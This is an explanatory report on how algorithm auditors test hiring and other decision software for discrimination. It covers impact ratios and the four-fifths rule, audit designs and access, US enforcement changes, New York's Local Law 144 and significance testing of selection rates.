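# How algorithm auditors test decision systems for discrimination and rule violations

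## What algorithm auditors do and where their methods come from

Algorithm auditors test software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit, and compare the results with a standard chosen in advance. The arithmetic is often simple. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software advances, which is 0.5 for the men and 0.4 for the women. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the men have a ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) use these figures in *Auditing the Audits* to explain the bias reports that New York City requires of some employers.

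A ratio of 0.8 exactly meets the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats anything lower as evidence of discrimination. If one fewer woman had been selected, the ratio would be 0.78. So an auditor would want to know whether the gap could be due to chance, whether all 200 people applied for the same job, how many applicants left the question about sex blank, and what the software was scoring. Gerchick and colleagues point out that a test of one tool in isolation is incomplete, because applicants usually pass through several tools and several human recruiters.

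Some software only scores people without choosing who advances, so the auditor needs a cut-off to compute a rate for each group. The New York reports use the sample's median score as the cut-off and give the share of each group that scored above it.

### Treatment and effect

In this report, a decision system is software that scores, ranks, selects or rejects people, or recommends that someone do so. California law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), similarly defines such a system as a computation whose simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The software is still part of the decision when a recruiter clicks "reject" on its advice. An auditor is a person or firm that tests such a system against a stated standard and reports the result to the owner, the public, a regulator or a court. Auditors are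 independent if they did not build, sell or use the system.

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. US employment law recognises two forms of it, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, apply to hiring software. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face gives protected groups substantially different outcomes. (American hiring guidance says "adverse impact".)

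A system can have a disparate impact without disparate treatment, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a program might never see applicants' sex but reject anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. If 10 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have such a gap, the program advances 90 men and 60 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.67. Another program might require a test score of 70 from women and 60 from men. This is disparate treatment, because a woman who scored 65 is rejected while a man with the same score advances. But if the women in this year's pool happened to do better on the test, half of each group might pass, and the impact ratio would be 1.

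The two faults need different tests. An auditor can find the first program's fault by comparing selection rates, but that comparison misses the fault in the second. To find that one, the auditor can submit the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, provided the score falls between 60 and 70. This test would miss the first program's fault. Developers often keep sex and race out of the software's inputs to try to avoid disparate treatment, but an auditor needs to know the applicants' sex and race to measure disparate impact.

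In a well-known case of a neutral-looking rule with unequal effects, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, although the real concern was medical need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount researchers' 2019 finding that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because less money had gone to Black patients with comparable illnesses. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm predicted costs competently, so a check of its accuracy at that task would not have revealed the problem.

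### Who does the auditing

Auditors differ most in who gives them access and who pays them. Internal auditors work for the company whose system they test. They can see code and data and are well placed to get faults fixed, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, observes that the public rarely learns what they found. Amazon's own review of a résumé-screening tool found that it discriminated against women, and the company eventually dropped the tool. Amazon did not announce this, and according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the story came out only a few years later, through a Reuters reporter.

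How much paid outside auditors can see depends largely on their contract. HireVue, which sells candidate assessments, hired the audit firm ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing). ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but it did not analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required readers of the report to accept a nondisclosure agreement. Wilson and his co-auditors at Northeastern University had much more access when they examined pymetrics, another screening company. They had source code, documentation and data, and they kept the right to publish. They call this a cooperative audit because outsiders did the testing with an insider's access.

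Brookings notes that both sets of auditors took payment, and that the firm that depends on such fees produced the less thorough audit. Two cases are weak evidence, and ORCAA may simply have delivered the limited audit that HireVue ordered. Still, an auditor who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient with the current client. Brookings recommends that the company pay before it sees the results and that the auditor have no other business with the company.

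Researchers, journalists and campaign groups also test systems without asking the companies' permission. They include the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup, the American Civil Liberties Union and the non-profit Upturn. They are independent of the companies, and their work has done much to make the public aware of the problem, but they can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, a test of two recruitment platforms, which found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. This inconsistency is a fault in itself, and it also complicates every other test, because a difference in score between a man's version of a CV and a woman's may be noise.

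People usually call these arrangements first-party, second-party and third-party audits, but they use the terms loosely. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. When pymetrics marketed the Northeastern study as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Describing audits as internal, paid or uninvited avoids this dispute.

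### From housing testers to sock puppets

Audit studies are older than the software they now test. In the 1940s, activists began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally (Head and Metaxa, 2026, *AI Auditing*, University of Pennsylvania lecture). In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the formal audit study. Two testers with matching stories, one white and one Black, ask about the same flat, and the researcher compares the answers they get. The method's weakness is that any two testers differ in more than race, and testers who know what the researcher is looking for may help to produce it.

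Labour economists avoided this problem by sending employers fictitious résumés instead of people. The résumés were equivalent except for a cue such as the name, most famously in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Joanna Lahey used the same design to study age, sending out résumés for women aged 35 to 62 in Massachusetts and Florida. The younger applicants were 42 to 46 per cent more likely to get an interview offer. From about 2010 the applications moved online, and researchers soon began testing software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that Google's advertisements were 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record beside a Black-sounding name than beside a white-sounding one.

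Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) turned these scattered tests into a programme in *Auditing Algorithms*. Their opening example is SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines ran and travel agents across the country used. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the staff chose sorting criteria that put American's flights first. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their criteria to anyone who asked. Disclosure is one way to audit an algorithm, and *Auditing Algorithms* describes four others.

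| Design | What the auditor does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains and reads the algorithm | Does not disturb the system | Owners keep code secret, and code without its data may reveal little |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users about what the platform showed them, or collects their saved results | Carries little legal risk | Cannot isolate causes; memories are unreliable and balanced samples are hard to recruit |
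| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries and records the answers | Suits information that is already public | Involves no random assignment, and may break terms of service or computer-crime law |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen characteristics | Gives close control over what varies | Feeds false data to the platform, with the same legal risk as scraping |
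| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits people to act as the testers | Keeps much of that control while avoiding automated access | Costs money for every tester |

"Auditing Algorithms" (2014) describes the crowdsourced design as the most promising, largely for legal reasons. Under the paper's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a researcher who ran a program that acted like a user risked prosecution, while one who hired a person to do the same thing probably did not. The paper's doubts about reading code depend less on the law at the time. Programmers don't write a line that tells a system to discriminate if the applicant is not white. A system's behavior depends on both its code and the data it processes, so an auditor generally has to submit test cases and examine the results.

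Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across a city, with little focus on any single landlord, whereas an algorithm audit usually concerns one company, which can be expected to fight back. Sandvig and colleagues compare algorithm auditing to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry.

Later auditors adapted these designs. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues returned to housing, where this kind of testing began, and built sock-puppet profiles that each had the traits of a particular demographic group. Wilson and colleagues place their pymetrics study closest to the code audit, except that the company knew about it. Sandvig's group had wanted the audited party to be unaware, as in the housing tests.

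### The attempt to make it a profession

In 2010 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed that companies disclose their algorithms to expert third parties, who would hold them in escrow and inspect them on the public's behalf. This would require people competent to inspect algorithms, and for a long time there were hardly any. *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to algorithm auditing. Of the 152 who answered its survey, only 56 had ever taken part in an audit. "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point," Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told the researchers. Their recommendations included a formal system for evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them.

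The field in 2026 is larger and still loosely organised. The main kinds of firm and body are these:

- Specialist firms such as ORCAA and BABL AI test clients' systems for a fee. BABL AI also trains auditors; its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) lists courses in machine learning, risk assessment, governance, the statistics of bias testing and audit practice, with an exam and a code of conduct.
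- Consultancies and law firms, which Head and Metaxa count among today's auditors, offer audits alongside their other services.
- The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors started in 2023 with plans for a code of conduct, training and eventually certification, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*.
- ForHumanity, a non-profit, drafts audit criteria and certification schemes with the help of more than 1,500 contributors, by the count in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023).
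- The engineering body IEEE authorises assessors to evaluate AI systems against ethical criteria and awards a certification mark to those that pass.
- The Institute of Internal Auditors teaches in-house auditors of all kinds how to examine AI systems, most recently in its webinar *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026).

Algorithm auditing does not yet have rules that bind the whole field. Auditors who met in Seville in June 2025 said it lacked consistent terms, defined scope, professional standards, agreed qualifications and agreed methods, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. About two-thirds of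 the audits were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence about research than about what firms do for clients.

California has gone furthest towards an official register of auditors. Under a law signed in September 2026, the state must set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so a purely voluntary bias test may fall outside it. The legislature softened the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to the summary carried by CalMatters, the enacted version forbids them from seeking or accepting one while the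 audit is under way, and adds a general ban on conflicts of interest.

### Real records or invented ones

Auditors can test a system with historical data, which are records of real people it has already assessed, or with synthetic data, which a person or machine has created for the test. Historical records show what happened to applicants, but they are hard to obtain and cannot by themselves show why two groups fared differently. Synthetic data let auditors change one characteristic and keep the rest the same, but the findings apply to real applicants only to the extent that the invented ones resemble them.

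An auditor's access can determine which method they use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. They describe themselves as the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at that scale. Auditors with inside access can combine real and synthetic data. At pymetrics, the Northeastern team used data from people who had taken the company's assessments and generated synthetic data to stress-test the code.

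## Setting the standard, the scope and the access

Whichever kind of data an auditor uses, the first job is to write down what result would count as a failure. An auditor who waits until the results are in can often choose between a pass and a fail. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women. If the employer advances the top half, 55 men and 45 women go through, and the women's impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer uses the same scores but advances only the top 30 per cent, 35 men and 25 women go through, and the ratio is 0.71.

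The choice of metric also affects the result. If 98 of 100 men and 92 of 100 women pass a screen, the impact ratio is 0.94, a comfortable pass, yet the software rejects women four times as often as men. Auditors must also choose groups and datasets, and three cut-offs, four ways of grouping people and five date ranges already make 60 combinations. Suppose a biased system has a three-in-four chance of failing any one reasonable test. If an auditor could run ten independent tests, the system would have a 94 per cent chance of passing at least one. Real tests overlap because they reuse the same applicants, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above the one-in-four chance of passing a single test. Even an honest auditor who believes that a system is fair will easily find a reason to treat the failing combination as the exception.

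A usable standard for one hiring tool might cover everyone who applied for a sales job between January and June. It might require the share of each sex and racial group scoring above the employer's actual cut-off to be at least 0.8 of the highest group's share, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 applicants. It should also include rules for incomplete records. For example, Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics dropped players who had missed more than two of its twelve games and filled the remaining gaps with median values. Brookings advises auditors to examine such data cleaning, since dropping people can change the result. If an unforeseen problem makes the plan unworkable, the auditor can explain the change and report both results.

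### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines as they appear in the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), agencies will "generally" treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. They can also find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. They may discount a ratio below 0.8 if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere.

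Nobody seems to have derived the four-fifths figure from anything. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to Californian guidance from 1972 and found no official justification. By one account, some of those present at the drafting wanted 70 per cent and others 90, and they also wanted a first check that enforcement staff could do without a statistical test. The EEOC had a similar need in 1978, when it had to decide which of an estimated 80,000 investigations a year to pursue. The agencies' questions and answers described the rule as "not intended as a legal definition".

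The legal test has three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of this body of law, sets them out:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
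2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, so an employer can fail the four-fifths rule and still be within the law. Even at that step, according to Watkins and Chen, courts give more weight to significance tests, which estimate how easily chance could have produced the gap. An employer that passes the rule can still lose in court, since one federal court decided that technically satisfying it was not enough to defeat a claim.

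The most practical objection to the ratio is that it doesn't account for sample size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* reports that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial fraction of fair procedures. With 50 applicants in each of two groups and a true selection rate of 50 per cent for both, chance alone will push the ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. If one group's true rate is only 35 per cent, the rule will miss the gap more than a quarter of the time. The ratio can also exaggerate tiny differences. Selection rates of 2 and 1.5 per cent differ by only half a percentage point, but their ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule.

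Watkins and Chen object more to how computer scientists have turned the rule into a formula called "disparate impact", left out the exceptions, and built it into popular fairness toolkits. The formula can reverse the Guidelines' result. It fails a ratio of exactly 0.8, which the Guidelines pass, and it always divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's, while the Guidelines compare rates with the highest one. If a firm selects 60 per cent of a minority and 40 per cent of the majority, the formula gives 1.5, a pass, but the Guidelines' method gives 0.67, a fail. The rule also does not carry over to other fields. The federal fair-lending regulations do not mention it, so an auditor who applies it to a lender should say that the threshold comes from employment law.

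### US enforcement since 2025

Under the Biden administration, the EEOC had begun to apply disparate-impact law to software, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The order made such enforcement a low priority for all agencies and required a review of pending cases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025).

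That September the EEOC told its staff in an internal memo to close, with limited exceptions, every pending charge based solely on disparate impact, or unintentional discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the workers would get letters giving them 90 days to sue. The agency has also cut many of its statistician and labour economist posts, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), which calls such staff critical to cases about hiring software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination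 Cases*.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion in June 2026 and called the Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues mainly that the threat of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters outscored others on a promotion exam and the city had to choose between risking a lawsuit and throwing out the results because of race. On the office's reading, unequal outcomes matter only as evidence of likely discriminatory intent, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that requirements that shut out Black workers and had little to do with the job were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

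In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older view. Burrows argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this test suits software well because software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. More auditing will not settle the disagreement, which is about whether an unnecessary barrier is wrong in itself or only as a sign of a hidden motive.

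The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. Anyone citing the Guidelines should check whether the rule has been published. Title VII itself does not change, and workers and state agencies can still sue under its disparate-impact provisions. Employers would lose an agreed method of proving that a test is related to the job, although courts may keep using it. Auditors can still choose 0.8 as a threshold, but they should present it as their choice, give its source and date, and avoid calling it the federal definition of fairness.

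### Process standards and plain rules

A process standard specifies work that the system's owner must do, whereas a numeric standard such as the four-fifths rule specifies a result. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and correction of faults. A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes sources of bias and ways to measure them, and the engineering standard IEEE 7003 sets out steps for finding and documenting bias over a system's life. None of these documents sets a maximum gap between groups, so a company could have complete paperwork even if its software produced an impact ratio of 0.6. However, an auditor who only computes ratios would not notice that nobody is responsible for retesting the software after an update.

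The Uniform Guidelines combine the two approaches. If the ratio indicates adverse impact, the employer is supposed to validate the procedure, for instance with a study showing that scores predict job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study and regards the burden as unlawful. Employers are also supposed to look for equally valid procedures with less impact, a step that a ratio test alone would not include.

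Some standards do not require the auditor to compare groups. A benefits programme might have to accept every household below a certain income, or a lender's software might have to ignore race. One confirmed breach of such a rule among 10,000 cases is a failure. The hard part is defining the rule precisely, including whether income means last month's or last year's and how to treat a household exactly at the limit. Another rule might require that the same application get the same decision under a man's name and a woman's. Because some software is inconsistent, like the recruitment platforms that Privacy International tested, the auditor has to decide beforehand how many times to repeat each case and how much variation to allow.

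### Choosing the scope

The Guidelines call for records by sex and by five racial or ethnic groups. Checking sex and race separately can hide a large disparity between combined groups, such as white women and white men. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software advances 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Men and women then have the same selection rate, as do Black and white applicants, so every impact ratio is 1. But white women and Black men advance at only two-thirds the rate of the others. Splitting the groups further leaves fewer people in each and makes it more likely that at least one will show a disparity by chance. The auditor therefore needs a minimum group size as well as a list of groups. Age and disability need their own standards, since the Guidelines do not apply to the federal laws on either.

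The auditor also has to decide whom to compare the selected people with. Watkins and Chen give the example of women hired as firefighters in Brooklyn, whom one could compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. For screening software, applicants are the natural comparison group, but this group excludes anyone an earlier advertisement didn't reach.

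The auditor should test the cut-off that the employer uses. At pymetrics each client could set its own, but the usual ones were the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. Wilson and colleagues examined the company's claim that its models met the four-fifths rule at both. If the employer may move the cut-off later, the auditor can name a range in advance and test all of it. The auditor should also test the version of the model that the employer uses, because an audit done before a model is retrained is weak evidence about the retrained model.

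Vendors often run many models, for different clients and jobs. Brookings suggests auditing a random sample of them, perhaps drawn separately from each type of model or category of job. The HireVue audit left out the types of model most likely to be biased. Auditors can avoid choosing by pooling all positions, but the result can mislead badly. For example, an employer might select 80 per cent of applicants for one job and 20 per cent for another, with equal rates for men and women within each job. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job and 20 men and 80 women for the second, the employer selects 68 men and 32 women in all. The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, although the ratio within each job is 1.

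An auditor also has to choose whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, and recruiters then hire ten of each. The software's impact ratio is 0.7, and the whole process has a ratio of 1. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" provision, federal agencies would usually take no action over the software's ratio. But the recruiters' choices did not help the qualified women whom the software had already rejected, and the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an even final result does not bar a claim about one step. Title VII's requirement to identify a particular practice also supports examining the software separately. An auditor who can get both sets of figures should report both.

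### Levels of access

Auditors may get any of four kinds of access, or several at once.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Different answers to applications that differ in one trait; inconsistent answers; breaches of plain rules | Selection rates among real applicants; causes; faults in rare combinations of traits |
| Logs of past decisions | Selection rates by group; changes over time; how often recruiters overrule the software | Why the rates differ; the effect on groups that nobody recorded |
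| Source code, training data and trained models | Use of a protected characteristic or a close substitute; a poor target, such as cost in place of medical need; missing fairness checks | How staff use the scores in practice |
| Staff interviews and documents | Who sets the cut-off; what recruiters do with a low score; known problems | Whatever staff do not know or will not tell |

Brookings argues that an audit must have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models. One reason is the number of possible inputs. An application form with only 20 yes-or-no questions can be answered in more than a million ways. If the software penalises one rare combination of answers, an outsider could send thousands of applications without finding it, while the training data might show at once that nobody with that combination had ever been hired. An outsider also cannot use queries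 to measure disparate impact, which depends on who actually applies. And a company can limit the number of queries, or spot the test accounts and treat them differently.

Outside auditors can test a system without the company's permission. A company that grants access can narrow the questions, delay the files or demand secrecy, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to grant it. Outside tests also examine the system people face, with its current settings, whereas the code a company hands over may be out of date. These are strong reasons to allow tests without permission, but queries alone are not enough. If two otherwise identical applications repeatedly get different results, that is good evidence of a fault, however the auditor obtained it. Finding no such difference in a few thousand queries is much weaker evidence that the system is sound, and to establish that,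 the auditor needs the logs and the model. Auditors with inside access can also use outside queries to check what the company gave them.

### Keeping the audit honest

Auditors usually get access under a contract, and its terms can make that access much less valuable. Paying auditors before the results are in is one protection, and the Northeastern team was paid this way through a grant. Another is the right to publish. Brookings recommends that auditors have complete control over their public reports, apart from narrow exceptions for proprietary information that both sides agree on in advance, because otherwise a company can commission several audits and release only the most favorable one.

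The company should know the standard but not the test cases. If it learns which 500 fictitious applications the auditor will submit, it can adjust the software to handle those 500. The Northeastern auditors did not tell pymetrics what their examination would involve. But when the plan is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor settled it before seeing the data. One solution is to deposit a dated copy of the plan with a third party and release it with the results.

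Financial auditors work under more constraints than algorithm auditors. They follow common standards that limit their choices, and they can be liable if they take part in a client's fraud or negligently enable it. Brookings found no equivalent for algorithm auditors, so one who cleared a discriminatory system would share liability only if the contract provided for it.

The auditor must also make sure that the tested system is the one in use. Brookings advises against assuming good faith and wants companies to keep the deployed versions of their models, with the relevant data, for later inspection. Given a model and the logs, an auditor can rerun several hundred randomly chosen past applications and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If they differ, the company may have supplied another version, or the software may give unstable scores. Running each application several times on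 the supplied model helps to distinguish between these explanations. The auditor can also submit new cases through the ordinary application page, without warning, and compare their scores with those from the supplied copy.

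## Comparing selection rates in real records

Once an auditor has a log that matches the system in use, comparing selection rates takes five steps:

1. Obtain the decision log, with a row for each application and columns for the date, the job, the version of the model, the score and the decision.
2. Attach each applicant's sex and race, ideally as the applicant stated them.
3. Work out each group's selection rate and impact ratio.
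4. Test whether chance could easily have produced the gaps.
5. Report the counts behind every rate, including how many applicants have no group label.

Real logs need cleaning before auditors can analyse them. Bommasani and colleagues had to remove models that had never assessed a real applicant, applications without a score and near-identical duplicates from the records of pymetrics. The auditor also has to know what "selected" means. Gerchick and colleagues came across an audit of a plagiarism detector for programming tests, where selection counts against the applicant, so the group with the highest rate fares worst.

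New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate ratios for the two sexes, for seven racial or ethnic groups and for all 14 combinations. Employers must publish the number of applicants in each group next to the rates and ratios. If employers also publish the number selected, readers can recalculate the rates to check for errors. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the stated selection rate did not match the counts beside it.

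### Scores and the median

For systems that only score people, New York replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scored above the sample's median. In effect, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate as if the employer had advanced the top half of the applicants.

An employer with 1,000 applicants and ten interviews to offer will not select everyone who scores above the median, and groups with equal selection rates at the median can have very different rates at a stricter cut-off. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, construct an example in which two groups' scores both centre on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, half of each group scores above 50 and the impact ratio is 1. At a cut-off of 60, about 5 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the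 second are selected, and the ratio is 0.2.

They also examined real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and used 50 out of 100 as its cut-off. They checked each model once by sex and once by race, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, at least one group's ratio fell on different sides of 0.8 at the median and at the real cut-off. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the real cut-off. One model gave candidates of two or more races a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. The count slightly overstates the evidence, because another of the three was almost a tie, at 0.80 and 0.79. In the fourth case the median misled in the other direction, giving Asian candidates a ratio just under 0.8 when theirs was 0.91 at the cut-off.

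DCWP's first draft compared the groups' average scores, which was a worse method. Under one of the ten models, the ratio of Black candidates' average score to the top group's was 0.84, but their impact ratio at the real cut-off was 0.70.

Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off. The auditor can then report the average, or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates under that model, the share was only a third. The method is useful when nobody knows the cut-off or when employers can move it. If the cut-off is known, they prefer to use it.

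Coarse scores cause a further problem, because many people can tie at the median. Suppose a tool awards one to five stars to 100 men and 100 women, and the median is three. If 30 men and 20 women get four or five stars, and 40 men and 50 women get three, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 20/30, or 0.67, when only scores above the median count. Including the ties gives 70 of each and a ratio of 1. New York's definition counts only scores above the median, while the formula in *Local Law 144* includes the ties.

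### Testing for chance

The usual way to test a gap between two selection rates is the pooled two-proportion z-test. The auditor assumes that one underlying rate applies to both groups and works out how far apart the observed rates would then tend to fall. If x₁ of n₁ people pass in one group and x₂ of n₂ in the other, the pooled rate is

p = (x₁ + x₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

and the test statistic is

z = (x₁/n₁ − x₂/n₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

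The denominator of z is the standard error, roughly the typical size of a gap due to chance alone. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is 1.96 or more, or −1.96 or less. If the underlying rates were equal, this would happen about one time in 20.

Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.78. The pooled rate is 89/200, or 0.445, the standard error is 0.070, and z is 0.11/0.070, or about 1.6. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12 per cent of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the ratio is still 0.78, but the standard error falls to 0.022 and z rises to about 4.9. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a million times.

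Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The first condition tests for practical significance, meaning that the gap is big enough to matter. It keeps trivial differences in large samples from counting as adverse impact. For example, if software selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 49,000 of 100,000 women, z is 4.5, but the impact ratio is 0.98. The second condition is needed because small samples often produce ratios below 0.8 by chance.

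DCWP's notice includes an invented example that shows how the two measures can lead to different conclusions. The z column, added here, compares each group with white applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 | – |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 | 1.0 |
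| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 | 2.6 |

Three groups have a selection rate of 44 per cent, but the gap is statistically significant only for Black applicants, because there are more of them. Their ratio is still above 0.8, so an auditor who requires both a significant gap and a ratio below 0.8 before flagging a tool would pass this one. The Uniform Guidelines would still let an agency pursue the case. Requiring both conditions is a sensible way to pick out the worst cases among hundreds of positions, but it is a poor reason to ignore a well-measured gap of eight percentage points. New York does not require a significance test, and DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*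 (2023), leaves the decision to the auditor.

False alarms also become more likely as the auditor runs more comparisons. Among 20 comparisons where the underlying rates are equal, about one will cross 1.96 by chance. Bommasani and colleagues, who tested hundreds of positions, applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. Using the group with the highest selection rate as the reference adds to the problem, since that group's rate may be high partly by chance. The formula also treats every application as independent, so one person who applies five times should not count as five people.

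### Very small groups

In the same example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their selection rate is 0.79 times that of white men, who have the highest rate among the 14 combinations. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. The z-test gives a z-score of 0.9, but an exact test is better with so few people. The usual choice is Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of each way the selections could have been divided between the two groups. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

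New York lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is a strange cutoff, because the ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group and hardly at all on their share of the data. In a log of a million applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 19,000. In DCWP's second example, the auditor has to include a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants.

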